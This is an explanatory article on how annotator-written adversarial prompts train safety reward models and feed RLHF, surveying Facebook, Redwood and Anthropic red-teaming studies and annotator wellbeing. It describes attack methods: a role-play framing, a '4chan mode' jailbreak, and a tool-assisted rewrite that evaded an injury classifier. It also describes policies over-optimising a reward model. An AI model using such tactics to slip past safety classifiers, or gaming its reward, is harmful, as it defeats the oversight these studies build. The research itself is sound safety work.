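# Adversarial prompts written by annotators: how they train safety reward models and are reused in reinforcement learning from human feedback

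## How adversarial prompts enter reinforcement learning from human feedback

An adversarial prompt is a message written to make a language model give an unsafe reply. Companies that build chatbots pay people, called annotators, to write many of these prompts. An annotator might ask outright how to break into a house, or put the same request inside a short story. This work is a form of red teaming, which means deliberately probing a model for unsafe behaviour so that its developers can measure or correct it. Developers then use the prompts in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a prompt can enter at two points. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest published case of a developer using both, Meta's training of Llama 2. The two points are easy to confuse without some knowledge of how RLHF works.

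### Comparisons, a reward model, policy optimisation

RLHF normally begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. The first step is to collect comparisons, in which the model writes two or more replies to a prompt and an annotator picks the better one. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because comparisons cope better with inconsistent scoring. Comparisons are still noisy, and InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

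The second step turns the comparisons into a reward model, a model that gives any reply a single number predicting how much people would like it. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) It is usually a language model itself, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a score. The rule linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents as a simple and widely used choice: the probability that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Training then minimises, over all the pairs,

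loss = −log σ(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply)

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Some values show how the loss behaves.

| Chosen reply's lead | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| +1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

A pair of replies that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely changes the model, while a pair in the wrong order pushes the preferred reply's score up relative to the other. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and a high score does not mean that a reply is safe. If an annotator compares two dangerous replies and picks the milder one, that reply gets the higher score even though it is still dangerous.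 This matters for a safety reward model because developers train it mainly on judgements of which reply is safer.

The third step is policy optimisation. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training. The policy answers prompts from some set D, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm updates the policy towards replies with high scores. Formally, it looks for the policy π that maximises

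average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

with prompts x drawn from D and replies y written by π. Here r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the model as it stood at the start. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted: take the replies the policy now writes, ask how much more probable each has become than it was under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If typical replies have become twenty times as probable, the divergence is about 3. The coefficient β sets the price of drift.

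According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), one reason for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy's replies similar to those the reward model saw in training. Developers differ on how strong the penalty needs to be. In Anthropic's first large RLHF project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the coefficient at 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty seldom lowered the policy's reward by more than 0.1, and they suspected that they could have left it out.

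### Two ways to chase the score

The usual algorithm for the third step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a second learned model, the value function, estimates the expected score. The advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. Replies that score above the estimate should become more probable, and those that score below it less probable. PPO limits how much any one batch can change the policy. It computes the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability when the policy wrote the reply, and clips that ratio to a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. If the advantage is +2, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.2 increases the objective from 2 to 2.4, but raising it further to 1.5 adds nothing, so there is no incentive to go past 1.2. The policy therefore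 changes in small steps and writes new replies after each one. Clipping limits the change between one update and the next, whereas the KL penalty measures distance from the starting model over the whole run.

In rejection sampling, a cruder method, the policy writes several replies to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the best. The developer may then give that reply to an annotator as one side of a new comparison, as Bai and colleagues did, most often with 16 samples, or train the policy on it, as Meta did. The chosen replies stay close to what the policy usually writes. Keeping the best of n replies produces a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 1.8 for 16 replies. The method also requires a policy that can already write a good reply. If nine in ten replies to an adversarial prompt are unsafe, 16 samples will include at least one safe reply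 about 81% of the time, but if the policy never answers that prompt safely, more samples will not help. Touvron and colleagues contrast the breadth of rejection sampling, which explores many replies from a fixed policy, with the depth of PPO, which takes one reply per prompt from a policy that has just been updated.

### One prompt, two jobs

An annotator might ask a chatbot to play a retired burglar teaching an apprentice to open a neighbour's front door. The model gives two replies, both in character. In the first, the burglar gives working instructions. In the second, he talks about his years in prison and sends the apprentice home. The annotator picks the second as safer.

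The prompt is first used as the context for that comparison. If the reward model scores the instructions one point above the prison story, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the story's score relative to the instructions' score. This stage does not update the policy.

In its second use, the prompt goes into D. The developer discards the two old replies and the annotator's choice, and gives the policy only the prompt. The policy writes a new reply, which no person needs to read. In this reply, the burglar might explain the lock but leave out the last step. If the reward model scores the reply −0.5 and the value function predicted 0.3, PPO makes similar replies less probable. All the human judgement in this update comes through the reward model, which was trained on people's choices between other replies.

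Bai and colleagues describe a routine procedure in which they train the preference model, then extract all the prompts from its comparison data and train the policy on them. They drew 137,000 prompts from that source and added 369,000 that a language model had written in imitation of human ones. But RLHF doesn't require the reward model and the policy to be trained on the same prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used separate sets, with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, some of them written by contractors, and about 31,000 for PPO, all from customers of OpenAI's API. They ran no adversarial exercise, but suggested one for future work. A developer who pays for adversarial prompts and trains a safety reward model on them therefore still has to decide whether to include them in D, the set of prompts used for reinforcement learning.

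### The case for reuse, and its limit

The main reason to put adversarial prompts into D is that unsafe replies may otherwise be too rare to have much effect on training. Policy optimisation raises the average reward over D, and a safety score can only correct unsafe replies that the policy writes. If 100 of 100,000 prompts drew unsafe replies, a policy that fixed all of them, gaining three points each time, would raise its average reward by 0.003. A slight change of tone worth 0.01 on every prompt would raise it more than three times as much. In batches of 512, a prompt that drew an unsafe reply would appear about once every two batches, and on all other prompts the safety reward model would be comparing harmless replies with each other.

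This argument assumes that the policy learns little about rare prompts from common ones, which is not always true. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages although more than 96% of its training data was English, and caution might spread in the same way. However, when a prompt told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. This seems consistent with a D that lacks adversarial prompts, but Ouyang and colleagues had also told their contractors to put helpfulness first when comparing replies, which could explain the result too. If the reward model itself favoured compliance, adding more adversarial prompts to D would not have helped much.

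Reusing adversarial prompts in reinforcement learning is only as good as the reward model's scores, which are least reliable on prompts and replies unlike those it trained on. Bai and colleagues gave their preference model two human-written answers to a question about US presidential elections. A fluent answer that got the number of electors wrong scored much higher than one that admitted not knowing. All of the model's training comparisons had been between replies written by models, and they thought this might explain the mistake. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing replies that nobody has compared, and if some of them earn high scores by mistake, training makes those replies more common.

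Over-optimisation means training a policy so far against a reward model that the score rises but the behaviour people want does not improve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those models. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. For rejection sampling, that score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty coefficient). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

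More comparisons push the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the divergence a developer can usefully allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data adds only about 2.3 units. Their theory also contains a term for how far comparisons on one prompt inform the replies to another. They call the term stylised, and it isn't central to their analysis, but it implies that when little carries over between prompts, a large set of comparisons is worth no more than a small one. That is a reason to prefer prompts for D that the reward model was trained on, although the replies to those prompts will still change as the policy changes.

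It is not fully settled whether the popular KL penalty protects against this. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that runs with larger reward models did better with a weaker penalty, which fits the idea that better reward models are harder to over-optimise. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have, though they thought this might depend on their settings. Neither they nor Aouad and colleagues studied safety scores on adversarial prompts, so their curves are a good analogy here but not direct evidence.

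### Robustness and coverage

People who defend collecting and reusing adversarial prompts tend to promise both robustness and coverage. Robustness is how well a model stays safe under attack, including attacks unlike those in its training. Coverage is the range of harms, attack styles, languages and users that a set of prompts represents. Researchers can in principle measure coverage before training by counting what the prompts include, but they can measure robustness only by attacking the model. Touvron and colleagues describe safety as a long-tail problem, in which the trouble comes from a small number of very specific cases. Coverage matters because a narrow set of prompts will miss those cases.

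An invented example shows how they differ. It has two harms, burglary and bad medical advice, and two attack styles, role play and false premises, which makes four combinations. A developer has prompts only for burglary by role play, and the model gives unsafe replies to 40% of new attacks in each combination.

Suppose the developer collects several thousand more prompts for burglary by role play and uses them to train both the reward model and the policy. The policy learns to treat a request inside a story as it would treat the same request made directly. Unsafe replies fall to 5% for burglary by role play and to 15% for medical role play, which was never in the training data. The model is now more robust, but the training prompts still cover one in four combinations of topic and tactic.

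Suppose the developer instead writes ten prompts for each missing combination and mixes them into a D of 100,000 prompts. Every combination is now covered, but thirty new prompts hardly change the average reward, and the reward model was trained on too few similar comparisons to score the replies well. New attacks still succeed 40% of the time. A table of prompts by category would make the second dataset look much better than the first, but only new attacks on both models, written by people who did not write the training prompts, would show which model was safer.

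## 2019 to 2022: People paid to break classifiers and chatbots

In 2019 researchers at Facebook paid crowdworkers to attack a classifier, a model that labels messages as offensive or safe. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in less than a day after users provoked it into posting offensive tweets. The paper describes a cycle borrowed from secure programming. The researchers build a classifier, crowdworkers break it by writing offensive messages that it labels safe, and the researchers fix it by retraining it on those messages. Then the crowdworkers attack the new version.

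The first classifier was trained on about 115,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers had to write messages unfit for a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. They could earn up to five points a session, with two tries at each point, but the points were worth no money. Half the time, the researchers suggested a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

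Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 messages. For comparison, the researchers collected 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who had no classifier to beat. In a sample of 100 messages of each kind, annotators found profanity in 13% of the comparison messages and none of the first-round attacks. The attacks used negation more often (23% versus 12%), as well as figurative language (19% versus 11%).

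Dinan and colleagues trained one series of classifiers on the attacks and another on the ordinary messages, adding nine safe messages for every offensive one. They scored the classifiers by F1, which has a maximum of 100 and combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags).

| Test messages | Original classifier | With ordinary offensive messages | With attacks |
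|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Attacks, round 3 only | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The zeros are uninformative because every attack in the test set had already fooled the original classifier. Training on ordinary offensive messages gave some protection, but very little against the third round. Training on attacks worked much better against that round. On the Wikipedia comments, it raised recall from 82% to 86% but lowered precision from 85% to 71%, so the share of alarms that were false roughly doubled.

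These test attacks came from the same rounds of collection as the training attacks. The crowdworkers' results are more direct evidence, because the crowdworkers attacked the latest classifier with whatever they could think of. Their average score out of five fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 and then 1.6. The requirement to beat two classifiers doesn't explain the fall, since fewer than 1% of messages got past the newer one but were stopped by the original.

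The researchers then let crowdworkers reply within a conversation. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" This change in the attack brought the average score back up to 2.89, undoing a good part of the improvement, even though the classifier had trained on all three rounds. The researchers collected 3,000 of these offensive replies and used 2,400 for training. A classifier given the preceding conversation then reached an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for one given only the reply.

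### Provoking the chatbot

So far, people had written the offensive text. Dinan and colleagues ended by suggesting that the same cycle might make text-generating models safe, and Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) pursued this idea at the same laboratory in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with a bot, keeping them natural while trying to provoke an unsafe reply. An inoffensive question counted as a successful attack if the answer was offensive, so these messages were adversarial prompts in the full sense. The crowdworker marked each reply as safe or estimated how much of the population would find it unsafe, and three other people later checked the labels.

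Many crowdworkers began by swearing, which existing classifiers caught easily. New instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead. After allowing for the choice of bot and the crowdworker's experience, the odds that crowdworkers marked a bot's reply unsafe doubled under the new instructions, while the odds that independent checkers did so rose by about a fifth. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because the crowdworkers were judging their own success. Crowdworkers also got better at drawing out unsafe replies as a conversation went on. Xu and colleagues thought the crowdworkers were learning the weaknesses of the bot they were talking to, and recommended conversations long enough to allow this.

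The finished Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection contains 5,784 conversations with ten bots. Most of the bots were variants of Facebook's BlenderBot, and some were protected by filters. About 40% of the 78,874 messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. Bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 13% of safe ones.

A classifier trained on both these conversations and the older data reached an F1 of 80.8 on held-out conversations from the same collection. A classifier of the same size trained only on the older data scored 85.9 on the attacks from the 2019 project but 60.7 on the held-out conversations, so training on messages written to fool a classifier carried over only partly to conversations with a bot.

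Xu and colleagues then used several classifiers as filters for BlenderBot. Whenever a classifier flagged the user's message or the bot's reply, the system changed the subject, for example by offering to talk about paddleboarding. They had each system write the last reply in 180 adversarial conversations and asked three people to judge whether it was OK. Other people compared each system with plain BlenderBot and chose the one they would rather talk to at length.

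| System | Replies judged OK | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| Filter from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% | 55% |
| New filter, older data only | 87.2% | 45% |
| New filter, with bot conversations | 94.4% | 47% |
| BlenderBot retrained to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% |

None of the preferences differs significantly from an even split, so people didn't seem to mind the filters. The best filter also interrupted ordinary chat least, changing the subject in 0.3% of replies, compared with 2.6% for the version without the bot conversations. This improves on the 2019 result, which included extra false alarms.

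The improvement from 87.2% to 94.4% is 13 replies out of 180. The test also favours the new filter, because 60 of the 180 conversations came from people attacking bots that used the older filters and none came from people attacking a bot that used the new one. Crowdworkers who had faced the new filter for 14 turns might have found weaknesses specific to it.

The last row of the table shows an attempt to make the chatbot itself safer. The researchers ran a classifier on BlenderBot's training conversations, and wherever it flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained BlenderBot to imitate the altered replies, without using the new adversarial conversations. Retraining worked less well than using the same classifier as a filter, which gave 87.2%, but nobody could remove the protection from a released model by leaving out the filter.

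### Time to failure

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had people attack each new version of a filter and timed them. They were interested in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in, they used a language model that reads three sentences of fan fiction and adds a fourth, which must not introduce an injury. They defined an injury as anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

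A separate safety classifier scores each sentence the story generator proposes. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the sentence and draws another, up to 100 times, a method called rejection sampling. The researchers trained the classifier against attacks but did not change the story generator.

They started with about 166,000 labelled passages and ran three rounds of attack:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if they thought it contained an injury and the score was below 0.05. This gave about 1,500 training examples.
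- GPT-3 paraphrased these attacks, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, about 12,500 for training.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a helper tool, producing 4,900 more. The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and listed replacements in order of how far each would lower it.

In one logged attack, a passage about searching through a hundred bodies initially scored 0.67. After 23 minutes of substitutions and manual edits, the passage still described the bodies, now as "mummified" and "rotting", but its score had fallen to 0.002.

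The researchers trained a new classifier after each round. They replaced ordinary passages with an equal number of attacks, so that extra data alone could not explain an improvement. For the main test, contractors used the tool to attack the original classifier and the three later ones. Over 14 days, each contractor faced one classifier a day, in random order and without knowing which it was. Contractors clocked in and out, and the system clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Other contractors checked that the submitted passages contained injuries. Time to failure is the total time spent attacking a classifier divided by the number of successful attacks.

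With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to break the original classifier and 26 minutes to break the final one. In a smaller test without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of 1.5 to 3.5 times, but both tests point to a doubling. The tool offset much of the gain from training, since people with it needed 26 minutes to break the final classifier, compared with 20 minutes for people without it to break the original.

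To test the classifiers on ordinary inputs, the researchers labelled 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two. They also rejected similar shares of the harmless passages, 25.5% and 24.5%, and raters liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. Adversarial training therefore neither visibly helped nor hurt performance on ordinary inputs. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the reliability to a very strict threshold, around 0.002. Such a strict threshold was practical because the generator could usually produce another acceptable sentence, and they left open whether this would hold for other kinds of text.

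### Why time new attacks instead of scoring old ones?

A score on old attacks is easier to obtain, but it depends on which classifier the attackers were facing. The interface accepts only attacks that fool the classifier, so that classifier misses all of them. Later classifiers do better on those attacks partly because they have trained on similar ones. In Redwood's tests, the final classifier caught more of the attacks aimed at earlier classifiers than those classifiers had, yet contractors still found a new failure every 26 minutes. People searching for new failures can change tactics when the old ones stop working, so they can find weaknesses that old attacks don't test for.

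Time to failure is also useful when failures on random passages are too rare to count. At two misses per 100,000 passages, the researchers would have needed to label about five million to collect 100 misses.

The old attacks that fooled the final classifier fooled earlier classifiers nearly as often, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start and were not introduced by training.

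The time needed to find an attack depends heavily on who is attacking and what they count as a success. Redwood's contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial passages, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones, and a misunderstanding with the labelling company had left them without an "unsure" option. A researcher who spent about an hour with the same tool found a much less ambiguous passage, in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The 26-minute average therefore describes these contractors using this tool, and comparing it with another laboratory's figure would mean little. It also covers only the time taken to discover an attack, which anyone can then reuse. For Llama 2, Meta later used the inverse measure, successful attacks per person per hour, and 26 minutes per attack is equivalent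 to about 2.3 per hour.

### From filters to rewards

By the spring of 2022, there was good reason to believe that human attacks could improve a filter against similar attacks. None of these three projects had tested whether human attacks could help train a chatbot through a reward. Xu and colleagues had changed BlenderBot by giving it replies to imitate. Ziegler and colleagues had tried reinforcement learning, including PPO, but only to train an automatic attacker. The attacker's passages had little variety and were often harmless ones that a classifier wrongly flagged.

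A classifier that worked as a filter would not necessarily work as a reward model. A filter only has to put each reply on the correct side of a threshold, and the system can discard the bad ones. A reward model can also be over-optimised. A weakness that takes a contractor 26 minutes to find might turn up much sooner when the policy is producing thousands of replies and training favours whatever scores well. But a policy that learned to answer adversarial prompts safely would not need to discard reply after reply, as Redwood's story generator did. Training such a policy required adversarial prompts written for a chatbot, and in 2022 Anthropic collected a larger set of attacks on its own models.

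## 2022: How Anthropic asked crowdworkers to attack a model

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its chatbots. They produced 38,961 attacks, each a whole conversation, and Anthropic published the data in August 2022. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the project in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, including the instructions, the pay and what they thought went wrong.

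Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with an AI assistant and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The instructions listed a few example topics. Crowdworkers were otherwise free to be creative, and had only to avoid obvious profanity and keep each attack to one subject. They wrote a short description of each planned attack before starting it. Anthropic asked for four turns of conversation. Most conversations had one to four, and some ran longer.

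At each turn the assistant gave two replies, and the crowdworker picked the more harmful one. Most RLHF comparisons ask for the better reply, but Ganguli and colleagues asked for the worse one for two reasons. First, a language model's replies to the same message vary, so showing two gives the attacker twice as many chances to get a harmful one. If 5% of the replies to a message are harmful, the chance that at least one of two is harmful is 9.75%. If 50% are harmful, the chance is 75%, so the second reply gives a larger proportional gain when the model seldom fails. Second, each choice produces a labelled pair for training a reward model. The developer only has to reverse the label, so that the reply the crowdworker did not pick counts as the chosen one.

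At the end, the crowdworker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). If the assistant politely refused at every turn, the crowdworker still had to call one of each pair of refusals more harmful, so only the rating of 0 showed that the attack had failed. Ganguli and colleagues considered "harmful" too subjective to define and left its meaning to the crowdworkers.

### The attacks that trained the reward model

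The system randomly assigned each crowdworker to one of twelve models, without revealing which. The models came in four types, each in three sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The plain model was given one sample conversation, enough to make it act as a chatbot. The prompted model was given 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The rejection sampling model generated 16 replies and showed the crowdworker the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. The fourth type was trained with RLHF.

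| Size | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The 17,739 attacks on the largest prompted model make up 46% of the total. Anthropic collected so many because it trained the reward model on the comparisons from these conversations. At one to four turns each, the conversations yielded between 18,000 and 71,000 comparisons. Ganguli and colleagues call the reward model's output a harmlessness score, and a lower score means a more harmful reply. The attacks in the last two columns therefore tested models that earlier attacks had helped to build, and some of these models were harder to attack, partly because they tended to dodge the question.

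### Fifty people wrote most of it

Anthropic hired 307 of the crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. On Mechanical Turk, it paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 in total, or about $1.50 per attack. With engineering and computing included, the full cost was at least ten times as high.

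About 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each, while everyone else wrote fewer than 30 each. At two sets an hour, 600 attacks take 60 hours. Some crowdworkers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for both differences when they compared how hard the models were to attack. The adjustment doesn't make the prompts more varied, though, and most of them are still attacks that those 50 people thought of.

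Only 115 crowdworkers filled in a survey about themselves. None was under 25, one identified as Hispanic, and 74 had at least a college degree. Because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not check whether people from different backgrounds wrote different attacks.

Paying crowdworkers per set encouraged shortcuts. Some reused the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". With 20 groups of people and 26 letters, this template would produce 520 attacks, worth at least $780 at Mechanical Turk rates. Experts in trust and safety, the branch of technology companies that deals with harmful content, had advised Anthropic to pay for time rather than quotas, mainly to reduce stress. Hourly pay might also have reduced the temptation to use templates. Ganguli and colleagues don't say how many attacks came from templates, so it is hard to know how much they inflate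 the total. A reward model probably learns much less from hundreds of nearly identical prompts than from hundreds of different ones.

### What the attackers tried, and what they missed

Reviewers tagged 1,000 of the attacks by topic, half on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and half on the RLHF model of the same size. Three people read each conversation, and each could apply up to two of 20 tags. The five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying and cheating), and bullying. Among these, attacks aimed at non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. Reviewers also often used the tag "Other", which suggests that a fixed list of harms would have missed some.

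A map of the whole data set, which placed similar conversations close together, showed a cluster of 916 attempts to extract personal information. In response, the assistant sometimes gave an address that did not exist.

Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, even though their models had been trained partly on Python code. They could have suggested such attacks in the instructions, but they had chosen to give little guidance, hoping to encourage creativity, and were unsure how much to give. Meta later gave its annotators a list of risk categories and attack styles.

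Anthropic staff found another gap by attacking the models themselves. When they asked the RLHF model to enter "4chan mode", after a web forum known for abusive posts, it produced offensive text. No such role-play attacks appear in the published data. This omission is more worrying than a missing topic because the same role can be used for almost any harmful request. Thousands of attacks by crowdworkers can also miss a weakness that a few people who know the model find through informal testing.

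### The people writing the attacks

Some of the most distressing topics are uncommon, which may be a side effect of protecting the crowdworkers. Anthropic encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk, so anyone who didn't want to write about child abuse could avoid it. In the instructions, Anthropic also warned them about what they might read and suggested taking breaks, such as a walk or a cup of tea with a friend, and switching between these attacks and less unpleasant work.

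Anthropic thought reviewing might be riskier than attacking, since reviewers had to read harmful conversations they had not started. It gave the reviewing only to Upwork freelancers, who were paid by the hour, could preview and skip a conversation, and shared a chat channel with the researchers. In a survey, the freelancers rated how strongly the work made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "ashamed" and 1.73 for "attentive".

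These figures come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 reviewers, not from the people who wrote the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues say the attackers also enjoyed the task, citing surveys and informal feedback, but publish no ratings from the attackers.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) contrast Anthropic's more positive findings with reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among red teamers. They argue that red teaming carries a distinct risk because the worker has to play a malicious person and help produce the harmful text, whereas a content moderator only looks at it. They support this mostly by analogy with actors, some of whom take on their characters' thoughts, and with a virtual reality experiment in which people showed stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was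 not real. They also borrow precautions from professions like acting, including debriefings that help people separate themselves from the role.

The analogies make harm plausible but can't show how common it is. Much of the direct evidence that Pendse and colleagues cite comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people doing various kinds of content work and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming.

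Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured 20 people's feelings before and after a 45-minute attack session. The participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom others often stereotype as less able, and they tried to make chatbots express that stereotype. Distress rose by a little more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, and negative feelings rose by about the same. Self-esteem did not change significantly, but participants felt afterward that others valued their group less. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of their reactions. Fourteen of the 20 still wanted more time, and participants described a sense of agency from helping to protect others.

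The session had no comparison group, and the psychological measures stopped that day, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted. The participants also wrote attacks about something personally painful, which Anthropic's crowdworkers were free to avoid. But Kim and colleagues had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and an ordinary crowd might include such people. The study also suggests that letting people choose their topics could reduce coverage. One participant based an attack on parents who would hire only tutors from prestigious universities, which an outsider might not have thought of.

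The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from content moderation. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied two groups of moderators, and about 26% of each group scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD. Moderators may see graphic images and video all day, so the figure cannot be applied to people writing text. But worse depression was also associated with a poorer workplace culture, which gives employers a reason to look at working conditions as well as content.

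In *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design sensitive online tasks and found no common practice for warning crowdworkers. One designer told workers they could stop at any time without penalty, but those who did lost their pay. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers by the completed set, which could create the same pressure to continue. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues asked crowdworkers, task designers and platform staff to work out better warnings. Workers wanted specific warnings, while one designer worried that most people would filter out sensitive tasks, leaving too few participants. A developer who wants attacks covering every kind of harm has a similar interest in keeping workers from opting out.

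### What counts as a successful attack?

Anthropic's crowdworkers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. To check such judgements, the three reviewers of each sampled conversation also rated the attack from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues compared all four ratings using Fleiss's kappa, which measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

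Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict, was 0.32. It was so low partly because it treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement. When the researchers counted 3 and 4 as success and everything else as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. If raters called 35% of attacks successful, two people answering at random in that proportion would agree 54.5% of the time, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed about 77% of the time. Leaving out the attacker's own rating raised kappa to 0.55, so attackers may have judged their own work a little differently from everyone else.

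These numbers describe ratings of whole conversations. The reward model learned from choices between two replies. A single crowdworker made each choice, and Ganguli and colleagues report no agreement figure for these choices. Choosing between a refusal and a set of instructions is probably easier than rating a conversation out of four, but choices between two refusals could be nearly random. Some indirect evidence suggests that the choices were sensible. Conversations that crowdworkers rated as more successful attacks tended to get lower harmlessness scores from the reward model, although the scores varied widely at every rating.

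Crowdworkers may also lack the knowledge to make some judgements. Ganguli and colleagues cite instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine as examples. Someone without training might judge the more detailed of two recipes to be more harmful even if it would never work, and the reward model would then learn to penalise detail more than danger. Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in specialist organisations, or letting crowdworkers flag attacks that need an expert.

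Researchers had not settled the question four years later. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many treated a reply as harmful if an existing classifier or language model judge labelled it that way. To see how much the choice of evaluator matters, they ran eight of them on the same replies from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. One set of 1,040 replies came from an automated attack that adds a computed string of characters to a harmful request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 by hand.

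The human labels gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, not a meaningful difference. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama 3 look weaker. A classifier from the benchmark HarmBench gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 2 look weaker, but this gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the replies, nearly all of them failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies the researcher had labelled as successes.

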